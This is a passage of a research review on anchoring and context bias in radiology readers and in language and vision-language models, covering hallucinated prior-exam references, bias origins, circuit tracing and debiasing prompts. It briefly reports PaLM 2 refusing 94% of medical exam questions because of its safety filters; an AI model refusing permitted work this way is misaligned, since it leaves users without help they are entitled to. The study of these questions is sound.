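Models that invent comparisons with earlier scans are stronger evidence that models learn habits from reports. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for 18 keywords that can refer to an earlier examination, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable". They found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. This figure overstates the share with real comparisons, because the most common keyword, "change", can also describe the current state of the lungs, as in "emphysematous change".

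In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of the generated reports referred to earlier examinations that the model had never received. When the researchers deleted sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the model, the invented references fell by 99.8% and the score for identifying the right diseases fell by 4.0%. The researchers used the same software to select the sentences for deletion and to count the references afterwards, so both steps would have missed any phrasing that it failed to recognise. But the reduction is so large that the training reports must have caused most of the invented comparisons.

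Claims about origin need this kind of experiment, but this one doesn't show where anchoring comes from, because a model that writes "unchanged" without an earlier report has nothing to anchor on. The equivalent experiment for anchoring would train one copy of a model on ordinary reports and another on reports by radiologists who read the same films without any context. Both copies would receive the same false prior reports. If the second copy followed them less often, the context in the training reports would be part of the cause.

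Supplying the missing context during training also reduces invented comparisons. Kang and co-workers trained one version of the small model MedGemma-4B on films alone and another on films with the history and earlier studies (*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*). They tested both on films alone and counted reports containing any of 33 words and phrases, such as "new", "stable" and "compared to". Training with context lowered the share of such reports from 22.9% to 10.7% for the findings section and from 43.8% to 25.8% for the impression (the report's summary). The second version had apparently learned to make comparisons mainly when it had something to compare, although some of the counted words can appear in reports that make no comparison.

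In the same experiment, when given only films, the version trained with context did about as well as the version trained on films alone. Its F1 score on the main test set was 40.6% compared with 40.2% for findings, and 51.6% compared with 52.7% for impressions. This is mild evidence against the idea that context teaches a model to neglect the film. However, neither version identified findings well, so there may have been little skill to lose.

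Later training can suppress a habit a model has learned from reports. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) tested preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Experts who reviewed 33 studies for the paper found references to earlier examinations in 33% of the original model's reports and 45% after ordinary further training on reports. Across three versions of preference training, the share ranged from 18% to 24%. The rise from 33% to 45% is only four reports and could easily be chance. The drop from 45% to 18% is nine reports, and the same trend appeared in the full dataset.

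### Swapping the post-training data

Itzhak and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on where language models in general get their cognitive biases, and concluded in favour of pretraining. They measured 32 biases, including anchoring, in models based on OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They chose these two because the training data and methods are public, and because post-training had moved some of their biases in opposite directions.

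OLMo's own instruction data for post-training is Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5's is Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained a version of each base model on each dataset. They repeated these four combinations with three random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples, which produced 12 models.

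The researchers then measured how similar the models were across their 32 bias scores. If the biases came mainly from the instruction data, the models trained on Tulu-2 should have had similar scores, whichever base model they started from. If the biases came mainly from pretraining, the models that started from OLMo should have had similar scores, whatever their instruction data.

The comparison used the silhouette score, which for each model is:

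silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The average score across all models is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for meaningless groups. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014.

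Pretraining therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases (a distance of 1.183, compared with 1.327). Instruction data had some influence too. When the researchers compared scores for individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias, grouping by instruction data also gave a statistically significant result (0.034, compared with 0.066 for grouping by base model).

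The scores for anchoring alone point the same way, but they vary a lot between seeds.

| Base model | Instruction data | Anchoring score with each seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.14, −0.03, 0.02 | 0.04 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.13, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.28, 0.29, −0.01 | 0.18 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.16, 0.10, 0.19 | 0.15 |

The six T5 models have an average anchoring score of 0.17 and the six OLMo models 0.06, while the averages for the two instruction datasets are identical. But one T5 model trained on Tulu-2 showed no anchoring, and another trained on the same data scored 0.29. With so few models, the gap between T5 and OLMo could be due to chance.

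The larger problem is that "pretraining" in this experiment covers more than the training text. OLMo and T5 learned from different text, but they also differ in size, architecture and training objective. OLMo learned to predict the next piece of text, while T5 learned to fill in missing passages. Any of these differences could have produced the different biases. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two base models with different architectures, and that pretraining models from scratch would have strengthened their claims but cost too much.

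They found the same pattern in six models that other groups had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. These two base models are much more alike in design than the first two, so architecture is less likely to explain the pattern. But all four base models learned from human writing, and none of the comparisons varied how many anchored judgements that writing contained. The results support the claim that a model's biases depend on its base model, but they don't show that the biases came from biased people.

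### What post-training adds

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, seems to support the opposite conclusion, but it did not test anchoring. It compared base models with post-trained versions on three other biases. The decoy effect occurs when an inferior third option changes the choice between two others. The certainty effect is a preference for a guaranteed outcome over a risky one that is worth more on average. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

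Post-training usually increased these biases. The certainty effect rose from 0.00 in the original GPT-3 to 0.67 in a version trained with human feedback, from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5, and from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral. The results for the decoy effect were more mixed.

The two papers are compatible if pretraining creates a tendency that becomes visible only after post-training. The base models may have appeared unbiased because they could barely answer questions, and a model that answers almost at random will show little bias. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score about 25%, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 28.6% and 23.0%. Some of the difference could also come from how the 2023 experiments measured answers. They scored base models by the probability of each possible answer but usually read the other models' choices from the text they wrote.

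Post-training can make a model's biases less like people's. In OLMo, it moved the certainty effect from 0.00 to −0.13 and one measure of belief bias from 0.04 to −0.32, where negative scores mean the reverse of the human bias. Instruction data can therefore change a bias a lot, even though models with the same base remain more alike overall.

Experiments on anchoring itself show that it exists before post-training. In Owusu and Feldman's slot-machine experiment, at least 92% of the base models' shifts were towards the number. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman repeated the experiment with 100 multiple-choice questions, each with nine possible answers, in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026). They measured how far the model's average estimate moved as a share of the range of answers.

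| Model | Shift towards a low number | Shift towards a high number | Questions where both shifts went the expected way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 11.2% | 13.4% | 93% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 14.1% | 20.2% | 66% |
| Llama, base | 3.5% | 4.2% | 85% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 6.3% | 2.3% | 58% |

Post-training made the average shift larger in three of the four comparisons, but also made the shifts less regular. Qwen and Llama differ from each other more than most of the base models differ from their tuned versions, which fits the conclusion that the base model matters more than post-training. But the comparison covers only two families, and they differ in many ways.

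Deference to users can't explain these results, because the base models weren't trained to please anyone and a slot machine's number doesn't express anyone's opinion. Deference might still explain why a model follows a doctor's mistaken suggestion. However, the two Claude models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested adopted more suggestions from a source described as trustworthy than from the user. This is weak evidence against special deference to users, because a trustworthy source deserves more weight.

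### Certainty and resistance

In Owusu and Feldman's experiment, the number influenced a model less when the model was more certain, whether or not the model was right. They defined certainty as the highest probability the model gave to any of the nine answers before they showed it the number. Across 600 observations, an increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a shift about four percentage points smaller. The main results were the same with 99 questions instead of 50.

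The link between certainty and resistance to anchoring could partly result from measuring the effect in percentage points. Suppose an anchor always lowers the log odds of the model's preferred answer by 0.5. An answer that starts at 50% falls 12 points to 38%, while one that starts at 95% falls only three points to 92%. The more certain answer appears four times as resistant, even though the change in log odds is the same. Repeating the analysis in log odds would show whether certainty really reduces the anchor's effect.

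The explanation matters for the claim that models and people anchor for the same reason, because any reader whose estimates followed the same arithmetic would appear to anchor more when unsure. It isn't needed to predict which answers an anchor is likely to change, since an answer at 95% is harder to overturn under either explanation.

Owusu and Feldman also conclude that post-training strengthens the link between certainty and resistance, but the evidence for this within a single model comes only from Qwen, where the link went from −0.023 before instruction tuning to −0.084 after it. In Llama, the link was about as strong before instruction tuning (−0.055) as after it (−0.053). When the researchers pooled the two base models, certainty made almost no difference to resistance, whereas it clearly did in the instruction-tuned models. They suggest that the base models' confidence scores were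 on different scales, which would hide the link in the pooled data.

If the finding applies to radiology, a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it needs the prior report. A model that is confidently wrong about a film would resist a false report, but it might also resist a correct one that could have corrected it. Testing this would require giving the model true and false reports on films that it reads with different degrees of certainty.

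### Tracing an anchor through a network

Researchers have also tried to find the parts of a model through which an anchor affects its answers. Owusu and colleagues compared each prompt containing a slot-machine number with a control prompt that replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length. They measured the correct answer's lead over the anchor's answer in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The anchor reduced this lead in all four models.

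They then looked for the connections responsible. A language model consists of many components arranged in layers, with information flowing from earlier components to later ones. For each connection, the researchers estimated how much the lead would change if they replaced the signal from the control prompt with the signal from the anchored one. They ranked the connections by this estimate and kept the highest-ranked ones at their control values, while setting all the others to their anchored values. If the selected connections carry the anchor's influence, protecting them should restore the lead:

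share restored = (lead with protected connections − lead with anchor) / (lead without anchor − lead with anchor)

For example, if the anchor reduces the lead from 3 to 1 and protecting 5% of the connections brings it back to 2.5, those connections restore 75% of the loss. The researchers averaged this share over selections of different sizes. The average was 92% to 97% when they ranked connections with the best method, and 60% to 71% when they ranked whole components in a similar way. The anchor's influence therefore seems to depend on particular connections between components, and there may be no single "anchoring component" to remove.

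Within a model, low and high anchors took effect through mostly the same connections. They shared about two-thirds of the top 5% of connections, and connections selected with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other.

A base model and its instruction-tuned version also shared about two-thirds of their top connections, but their rankings were not always interchangeable. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections in base Qwen restored 92% of the lead when the researchers used that model's own ranking, but only 29% when they used the tuned version's. In tuned Llama, the share restored fell from 41% to 17% when they used the base model's ranking. Post-training seems to leave the influence in roughly the same layers but change which connections matter most. The third of the connections that differ can evidently account for much of the effect, so someone who disables an anchoring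 route in a base model would need to check the result again after post-training.

Some of the routes the experiment traced may carry a simpler tendency than anchoring, which is to repeat a number that has just appeared. The slot machine's number was always one of the nine possible answers, and the control prompt had no number in its place. A model that adjusts too little from a starting value should also give more probability to answers near the anchor, so measuring those answers separately would help to distinguish anchoring from repetition.

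Other researchers have described anchoring as a "shallow" effect, meaning that it arises in a model's early layers. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models questions in pairs, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. They took ten questions on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had anchored, disrupted its internal signals, and restored them one at a time to see which affected the answer. For the words related to the anchor, restoring the signal affected the answer only in layers before the middle of the model.

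The anchor may still affect the answer after that point, however. A model passes information from one word to later words as it processes a text. Once the number's influence has moved on to the words of the final question, restoring the signal at the number will have little effect, even if the influence continues elsewhere. Owusu and colleagues also found the routes mostly in the earlier layers in Llama but mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen, so the shallowness may be specific to Llama rather than a general feature of anchoring.

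Huang and colleagues also found that reasoning models anchored less often. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 anchored on 22% and 25% of the questions, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and between 35% and 61% for the smaller models. The researchers suggest that reasoning brings in other information, which dilutes the anchor's early influence. But this explanation is still a guess, because the reasoning models were also larger and more capable than most of the others, and the researchers traced signals only in Llama.

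### From slot machines to prior reports

These experiments on the mechanism and origin of anchoring used models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models that misread chest films after a false prior report. Larger models may process irrelevant numbers differently. None of the experiments that traced signals or swapped instruction data included an image.

The kind of context matters even more than the size of the model, because a prior report is evidence, unlike a slot machine's number. A model could learn to ignore slot machines completely and still overestimate how reliable radiologists are, or it could be easily swayed by stray numbers and yet give a prior report about the right weight. The routes that Owusu and colleagues found may have no role in how a model uses a sentence such as "the upper lungs are clear".

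A closer test would apply the same methods to the base and post-trained versions of a vision-language model. Researchers could give both versions a film with a false prior report, and a control in which the report does not mention the finding. They could then check whether post-training changes the effect and whether the slot-machine routes mediate it.

### Expecting two kidneys

A model can also favour a wrong answer without any misleading text, because of expectations learned in training. The anatomy experiment in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* measured these expectations. Mayer, Kalinowski and their team collected 100 images of unusual anatomy, such as a hand with six fingers or kidneys fused into one, and matched them with 100 images of typical anatomy. They asked 25 models simple questions, such as how many kidneys the image showed.

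On average, the models answered 71% of the questions correctly for typical anatomy and 28% for unusual anatomy. The three medical students scored 91% on typical anatomy and 83% on unusual anatomy. The models' wrong answers mostly matched normal anatomy, and for patients with a single fused kidney they answered "two" in 96% of cases. Accuracy on unusual anatomy rose only from 25.0% in the smallest version of Qwen3-VL (2 billion parameters) to 25.9% in the largest (235 billion).

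A model can make these mistakes without imitating a human bias. Most people have two separate kidneys, so a model could learn to expect them from accurate text and then rely too heavily on that expectation.

Mayer and colleagues also reversed the expectation by adding text that suggested unusual anatomy. The models then failed on the typical images instead. A statement in the prompt could therefore override both what the models had learned and what the image showed. The researchers conclude that the text largely determined the answers, and warn that clinical context could anchor models in the same way.

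Poor vision could explain both results. About one in 500 people have kidneys fused at their lower ends, so the odds are 1 to 499 before seeing the image. If the information a model extracts from the image multiplies those odds by only 100, the probability of fused kidneys rises to 17%, and "two kidneys" is still the better answer. If the text then suggests that the anatomy is unusual, the same model should give up the typical answer readily. On this account, the models weigh their evidence reasonably but get far too little from images that are clear to a medical student. The comparison with the students may be slightly unfair, because they could have noticed after a few images that unusual anatomy was common in the test, while the models answered each question separately.

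The researchers' further checks don't settle where the failure occurs. They asked two models to draw boxes around the organs before counting them, and the gap between typical and unusual anatomy remained. The models' internal representations of typical and unusual images of the same body part were also very similar. Both results suggest that some of the information is lost before the model begins to write. But the second analysis averaged over the whole image, which could have hidden a small difference the model could use. When the researchers allowed the answer "Unsure", leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the unusual images and 3.1% of the typical ones.

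Misreading images can't fully explain the models' anchoring, because they also followed misleading details in written cases without images, more often than clinicians did. To find out how much it contributes in radiology, researchers could give a model a film, a false prior report and an accurate written description of what the film shows. If the model then stopped following the false report, its main problem would be reading the film. If it still followed the report, it would be giving the report too much weight despite having the evidence to reject it.

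## Remedies that warn or ask for reflection

The simplest remedies for anchoring leave the misleading text in place and ask the reader to treat it more carefully. General warnings about bias have helped doctors and models little. Structured reflection has helped some doctors, and specific instructions have helped models considerably. But most of these gains came in tests where the added text always pointed to a wrong answer. Such tests can't detect overcorrection, in which a reader gives useful context too little weight.

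Very little of the human evidence comes from radiologists. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that attempts in other specialties to reduce diagnostic error by debiasing doctors failed. No published trial appears to have tested whether warnings or reflection protect radiologists from a misleading history or prior report. The closest evidence comes mainly from students and hospital doctors working on invented or simplified cases.

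### Teaching readers about bias

A cognitive forcing strategy is a habit a doctor deliberately applies where a bias is likely, such as looking for a second injury after finding the first. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) taught such strategies to 145 medical students in a 90-minute seminar, while another 46 studied privately. The seminar covered satisfaction of search and availability bias, the tendency to choose a diagnosis because it comes to mind easily. More than three weeks later, all the students diagnosed cases that included an X-ray or a heart tracing.

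The training made no significant difference. In cases with two diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others searched for the second. In cases where a common diagnosis was tempting but wrong, 45% of each group found the right one. The researchers didn't assign students at random. They could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so the training may have had a small benefit.

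Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, reviews such experiments and concludes that teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce their errors. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* finds the evidence more mixed. It describes a randomised trial on bipolar disorder in children, in which mental health professionals trained in debiasing made fewer errors on written cases.

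A general warning has a similarly small effect on models. Wang and Redelmeier (2025), in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, asked a GPT model to keep in mind "cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning" while it answered ten cases. Its answers became 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%, so judging the warning by the model's explanations would greatly overestimate its effect.

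Warnings about a specific bias can work better. Schmidgall and colleagues warned models about the bias in each exam question. When a misleading sentence in the question presented a wrong answer as the most frequent diagnosis, the warning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.7% to 72.0%, nearly as high as without the sentence. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral improved only marginally. The researchers also tried adding an example of a biased answer to the prompt, but PaLM 2 then refused to answer 94% of the questions because requests for medical advice triggered its safety filters.

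Dietrich and co-workers tried both approaches on their radiology exam questions. In a "bias audit", they told the models to identify and disregard potentially misleading cues before answering. Separately, they gave the models one example of a misleading prompt that led to a wrong answer and asked them to avoid the same error. According to RSNA, the audit raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions, while the example raised it by 4.0 and 24.9. The table adds these gains to the average accuracy across the three misleading prompts.

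| Questions | Neutral prompt | Misleading prompts | With bias audit | With one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 84.8% | 72.9% | 78.5% | 76.9% |
| Image | 59.5% | 16.5% | 32.3% | 41.4% |

Neither approach restored the original accuracy. The gains on image questions may also overstate how well the models used the images. If each prompt suggested one wrong option, a model could score 33% by ruling it out and guessing among the other three, which is about what the models scored with the audit. They scored somewhat higher with the example, so it probably helped them do more than reject the suggestion.

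Nadkarni and Omar at Mount Sinai tested a more detailed instruction on their written cases. They asked the models to prioritise base rates (how common each disease is) and the full set of symptoms, and to treat vivid details such as travel, family history or occupation as "non-decisive unless they materially change the probability". In a separate test, they gave the opposite instruction, asking the models to avoid missing rare or serious diseases and to give substantial weight to such details. The table covers all 100 cases.

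| Models and instruction | Chose the lure, without and with the added detail | Chose the intended answer, with the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Main panel of 20, neutral | 23.1% to 57.9% | 35.4% |
| Main panel, base rates | 16.7% to 35.1% | 57.1% |
| Main panel, rare dangers | 48.1% to 75.1% | 18.9% |
| Three strongest, neutral | 22.6% to 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Three strongest, base rates | 15.9% to 25.6% | 68.5% |
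| Three strongest, rare dangers | 42.2% to 73.5% | 23.5% |

The base-rate instruction reduced the effect of the added detail from 35 points to 18 in the main panel and from 28 points to 10 in the three strongest models. Claude Opus 4.8 benefited most. With the instruction, it chose the intended answer in 75% of cases both with and without the detail.

But the instruction was also unusually well suited to the test. It named the kinds of detail the researchers had added, and it favoured common diseases, and the test's intended answers were the more probable ones. The instruction raised accuracy even without the added detail, from 61% to 70% in the main panel, so part of the gain came from a general preference for common diagnoses. The clinicians never received the instruction, so its effect on people is unknown.

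### Reflection and longer reasoning

Structured reflection has better support than teaching about bias. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which 36 internal medicine residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different diagnoses, and finally reanalysed those four step by step. Second-year residents initially scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalike cases and 2.19 on the others. Reflection raised their score on the lookalike cases to 2.03.

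Reflection also raised the first-year residents' score from 2.03 to 2.31, although they had shown no sign of availability bias. It may have improved their diagnoses in general. Some of the gain may also have come from seeing the cases twice, since no group reviewed the cases again without the structured steps. The bias is also hard to reproduce, and researchers who used the same method with 117 residents found no significant effect.

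A later analysis by the same group comes closer to the Mount Sinai test. Mamede, Splinter and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features*, examined errors caused by striking but irrelevant details. For example, a patient with weak muscles takes a statin, a drug that can damage muscle, but the real cause is an overactive thyroid. In the cases that called for reflection, doctors wrote down a first diagnosis and the findings for and against it. They then listed alternatives, with the findings for and against each, and made a final choice.

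Among 34 residents, reflection reduced the share of diagnoses that followed the irrelevant detail from 21% to 12% and raised the share of correct diagnoses from 43% to 52%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of reflection, because the residents had to rush the other cases to leave time for a word puzzle. The experts also identified the distracting details only after the experiment, but Mamede, van Gog and colleagues later confirmed in *Why do doctors make mistakes?* (2014) that such details cause errors. Adding one at the start of a complex case lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 43% to 18%.

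Reflection didn't help the 50 medical students in the 2012 analysis. The researchers suggest the students knew too little to recognise which findings distinguished one disease from another. A randomised trial by Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria, in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, supports that explanation. Residents practised comparing diseases that cause similar symptoms, and those who practised on the relevant diseases were about half as likely as the others to wrongly repeat a recent diagnosis. Norman likewise finds small but consistent benefits from helping doctors reorganise their knowledge.

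Supplying knowledge to models has been less successful, although the only close comparison used general questions and a much weaker form of teaching. Huang and colleagues gave two small models a helpful background fact with each question. Llama's anchoring rate rose from 34.7% to 50.5% of questions, while Qwen's stayed at 40.0%. Asking the models to think "carefully and cautiously" did not reduce anchoring either, with rates of 36.8% for Llama and 43.0% for Qwen. Prompting the models to set a standard for their answer before giving it reduced Llama's rate to 24.7%, but Qwen's was 40.8%.

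Models trained to reason at length resist misleading suggestions better, but they may also resist good ones. Lopez and colleagues had models choose a diagnosis, then presented them with a clinician's argument for a different one. Without reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 86.4% of the correct arguments when its own diagnosis was wrong, and 45.7% of the plausible wrong arguments when its own diagnosis was right. At its highest reasoning setting, these rates fell to 26.3% and 6.2%.

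Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell correct arguments from wrong ones (d′) separately from the reluctance to accept any argument (the criterion). Accepting a correct argument counts as a hit, and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. GPT-5's d′ was 1.21 without reasoning and 0.90 with it, while its criterion rose from −0.49 to 1.09. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to persuade but no better at telling correct arguments from wrong ones. The comparison is imperfect because a model that reasons makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to correct.

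### Considering the opposite or the worst

Doctors can also challenge their first diagnosis by asking what would count against it. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, built this question into a checklist called SLOW. Its letters prompted doctors to ask whether they were sure, look for missing or linked information, consider the opposite, and imagine the worst case. Doctors and students diagnosed ten cases online, and half of the participants had to complete the checklist after every case.

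The checklist group averaged 2.8 correct answers and the control group 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 fewer correct answers with the checklist to 0.45 more, which excludes the improvement of one case in ten that the researchers had hoped for. On a case designed to test whether doctors would accept an earlier diagnosis without questioning it, four people answered correctly with the checklist and three without it. But only 76 of the 300 recruits gave usable answers, and the trial couldn't isolate the effect of considering the opposite.

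Doctors in separate interviews liked the checklist and felt it improved their thinking. But in the trial it didn't significantly slow people down, and O’Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some clicked through it. *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* describes a checklist for radiographers who read images with AI. Their certainty fell by 20% to 40%, but only three participants changed their diagnosis.

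Asking a model to reconsider can increase anchoring. When Huang and colleagues gave their two models an extra turn to improve their answers, the share of anchored questions rose from 34.7% to 38.4% in Llama and from 40.0% to 48.0% in Qwen. The prompt asked for a better answer, not specifically for evidence against the first one, so it is only roughly equivalent to asking a model to consider the opposite.

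The Mount Sinai instruction to watch for rare dangers, which resembles the worst-case question in SLOW, raised lure selection in the main panel from 23% to 48% even without the added detail. But these models had to choose one answer, so the result doesn't show whether considering dangerous diagnoses would help patients.

### Telling the reader how far to trust advice

A reliability signal gives readers a reason to treat some advice more sceptically. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences reported a randomised trial of such signals in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained deliberate, serious errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation.

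The light was based on confidence ratings from three models from different families. According to the trial registration on Syfrah (2026), it was red when their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it was at least that high but below 100%, and green when it was 100%. Doctors who saw the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). If all the benefit came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points.

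The light reminded doctors to be careful and also gave them a second opinion from other models. Its benefit may be smaller outside the trial, because other models can probably spot an error planted in ChatGPT's advice more easily than one ChatGPT makes by itself, which they might make too. The published summary doesn't report the cases with correct advice separately, so it is unclear whether the light also led doctors to reject good recommendations.

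General warnings about AI had little effect on radiologists. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists grade 15 mammograms with AI suggestions that were wrong for eight of the 30 breasts. In one of the study's two experiments, some radiologists first watched a video about AI's strengths, its weaknesses or both. Radiologists followed both correct and incorrect suggestions whatever they had watched. But the study's seven groups averaged only about 13 people each, so modest effects would have been hard to detect.

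A signal about each case may be more useful. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, showing radiologists a heatmap with the AI's certainty improved their accuracy by 2.8%, while the heatmap alone didn't help. The AI's certainty also had the most influence on whether they changed their diagnosis.

Lopez and colleagues tested a similar signal on models by adding a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's notes. The statement eliminated the 10-point loss that a clinician's misleading list had caused in GPT-5 without reasoning. With the statement, 73.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's lists included the correct diagnosis, up from 67.3%. It did little to help GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash rank the correct diagnosis first.

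The prompt reduced the repetition of moderately harmful recommendations more than that of potentially fatal ones. Averaged across the three models and three versions of the prompt, the share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated at least once fell from 53.5% to 19.0%. The share of potentially fatal steps they repeated fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%, and one version of the prompt made GPT-5 repeat more of them.

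The models were partly right to respond to the statement of doubt, because an opinion that its author doubts is usually weaker evidence. It is therefore sensible for hospitals to record clinicians' real doubts. If software added the same statement to every note, it would misinform the model about clinicians who were confident.

### Why similar instructions have different effects

A model receives an instruction with every case, while a person has to remember it. Sherbino and colleagues tested students weeks after one seminar, so some may have forgotten what they learned. But forgetting can't explain why the SLOW checklist failed, because it appeared after every case. People can also complete a checklist without thinking. A model can fail similarly by writing about bias without changing its answer, as GPT did after Wang and Redelmeier's warning.

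The biggest difference between radiologists and models may be that a radiologist who doubts an old report can look at the upper lungs again, enlarge the image and notice something new. A standard vision-language model works from the same encoded version of the film however long it reasons, so it can't recover a faint nodule that the encoder lost. This may be why Restrepo's team saw almost no change when they told models to prioritise the film over the text. Instructions should work better when the model has extracted the right information but given it too little weight.

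Reflection also takes up a radiologist's time. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Steven Pauker and John Wong argue that reflection is practical only if doctors use it selectively. To do that, doctors must recognise which cases are misleading them, which is the problem reflection is supposed to solve. Software can apply a longer prompt to every film at little cost, but the prompt's flaws will then affect all of them.

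### Testing for overcorrection

An instruction to discount context can correct one judgement and spoil another. Suppose a model gives a prior report a likelihood ratio of 25 when the true ratio is 5. An instruction that halves the weight of all context in log odds would reduce the model's ratio to the correct 5. But if the model had already given another patient's history its correct ratio of 100, the same instruction would reduce that to 10. If that patient's pretest probability was 2%, the model's estimate would fall from 67% to 17%.

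Most of the tests of prompts couldn't have revealed this failure. The misleading text in Schmidgall's and Dietrich's tests was meant to favour wrong answers, and the lure in the Mount Sinai cases was never meant to be the best answer. So a model that ignored every travel history would have done well on these tests, even if it missed malaria in patients whose history and symptoms made it likely.

Lopez and colleagues did include helpful context. With their statement of uncertainty in the prompt, the model still benefited from an expert's list, both in including the correct diagnosis and in ranking it first. This is the best evidence that a prompt can protect a model without making it ignore good advice, although the model could still gain by copying the expert.

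Sherbino and colleagues included cases with only one diagnosis to check whether the training made students search too much. Students named a second, nonexistent diagnosis in 64% of these cases after the training and 77% without it. The training didn't have this effect, but with error rates this high in both groups, encouraging students to search harder could easily have added false alarms.

A test for radiology should include both misleading context and context that ought to decide the case. For the woman whose lung scarring came from smoke, readers could receive her scan with no history, with a false history of cancer and radiotherapy, or with the true history of smoke exposure. Experimenters would test each version with and without the instruction. A good remedy would weaken the effect of the false history but not that of the true one. Asking readers for probabilities would also reveal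 overcorrection too small to change the final diagnosis.

The same design can test radiologists. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* found that an AI prediction interfered with radiologists' use of valuable histories. A warning about anchoring could also interfere if it made them distrust every referral.

The value of an instruction then depends on how often the detail is decisive. The base-rate instruction raised the main panel's accuracy by about 22 points when the detail was misleading. If it also lowered accuracy by 30 points when the detail was decisive, it would reduce overall accuracy once more than 22/(22 + 30), or 42%, of the details were decisive. Doctors usually mention a trip or an old cancer because they think it matters, so decisive details are probably more common in hospitals than in tests designed to mislead.

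## Remedies that withhold, filter or delay the context

Hospitals and software developers can delay or remove misleading text instead of leaving it in place with a warning. A model that never receives an old report can't repeat its mistakes, but it also loses the report's useful information. There is little evidence that delaying the context makes radiologists' final readings more accurate.

### Looking at the images first

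Radiology journals have advised looking at the images before reading the history since at least 2002. Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Radiology*, repeat this advice and add that radiologists should read old reports only after reaching their own conclusions. Zhang and colleagues agree, and describe a 57-year-old woman whose gynaecologist had diagnosed an ovarian tumour. The mass was actually an intestinal tumour, and MRI showed it close to the small intestine and supplied by the intestine's vessels, but the radiologist also reported an ovarian tumour. A radiologist who had traced the vessels before reading the request would at least have had their own finding to weigh against the gynaecologist's opinion.

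No published trial appears to have tested whether reading the images before the history reduces radiologists' errors. There is better evidence that it could make the history less useful. In Berbaum and colleagues' experiment with children's films, readers lost about three-quarters of the history's benefit when they received it after the film instead of before. Searching the film again with the history in mind might recover some of that benefit, but it takes time.

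Withholding all clinical information may only slightly reduce the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading plain X-rays. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 experiment by Tudor in which five of them read a mixture of normal and abnormal films without clinical information, and again five months later with it. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, but practice may have contributed to the gain because the reading with clinical information always came second.

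Blinded reading is practical on a modest scale. For *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, a radiologist read 1,083 emergency department films in random order without being told the reason for the examination. The films came from MIMIC-CXR, which also contains the original reports by radiologists who had access to some clinical information. Comparing the two sets of reports could indicate how much context changes what radiologists write, although different people wrote them.

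### Sequential unmasking

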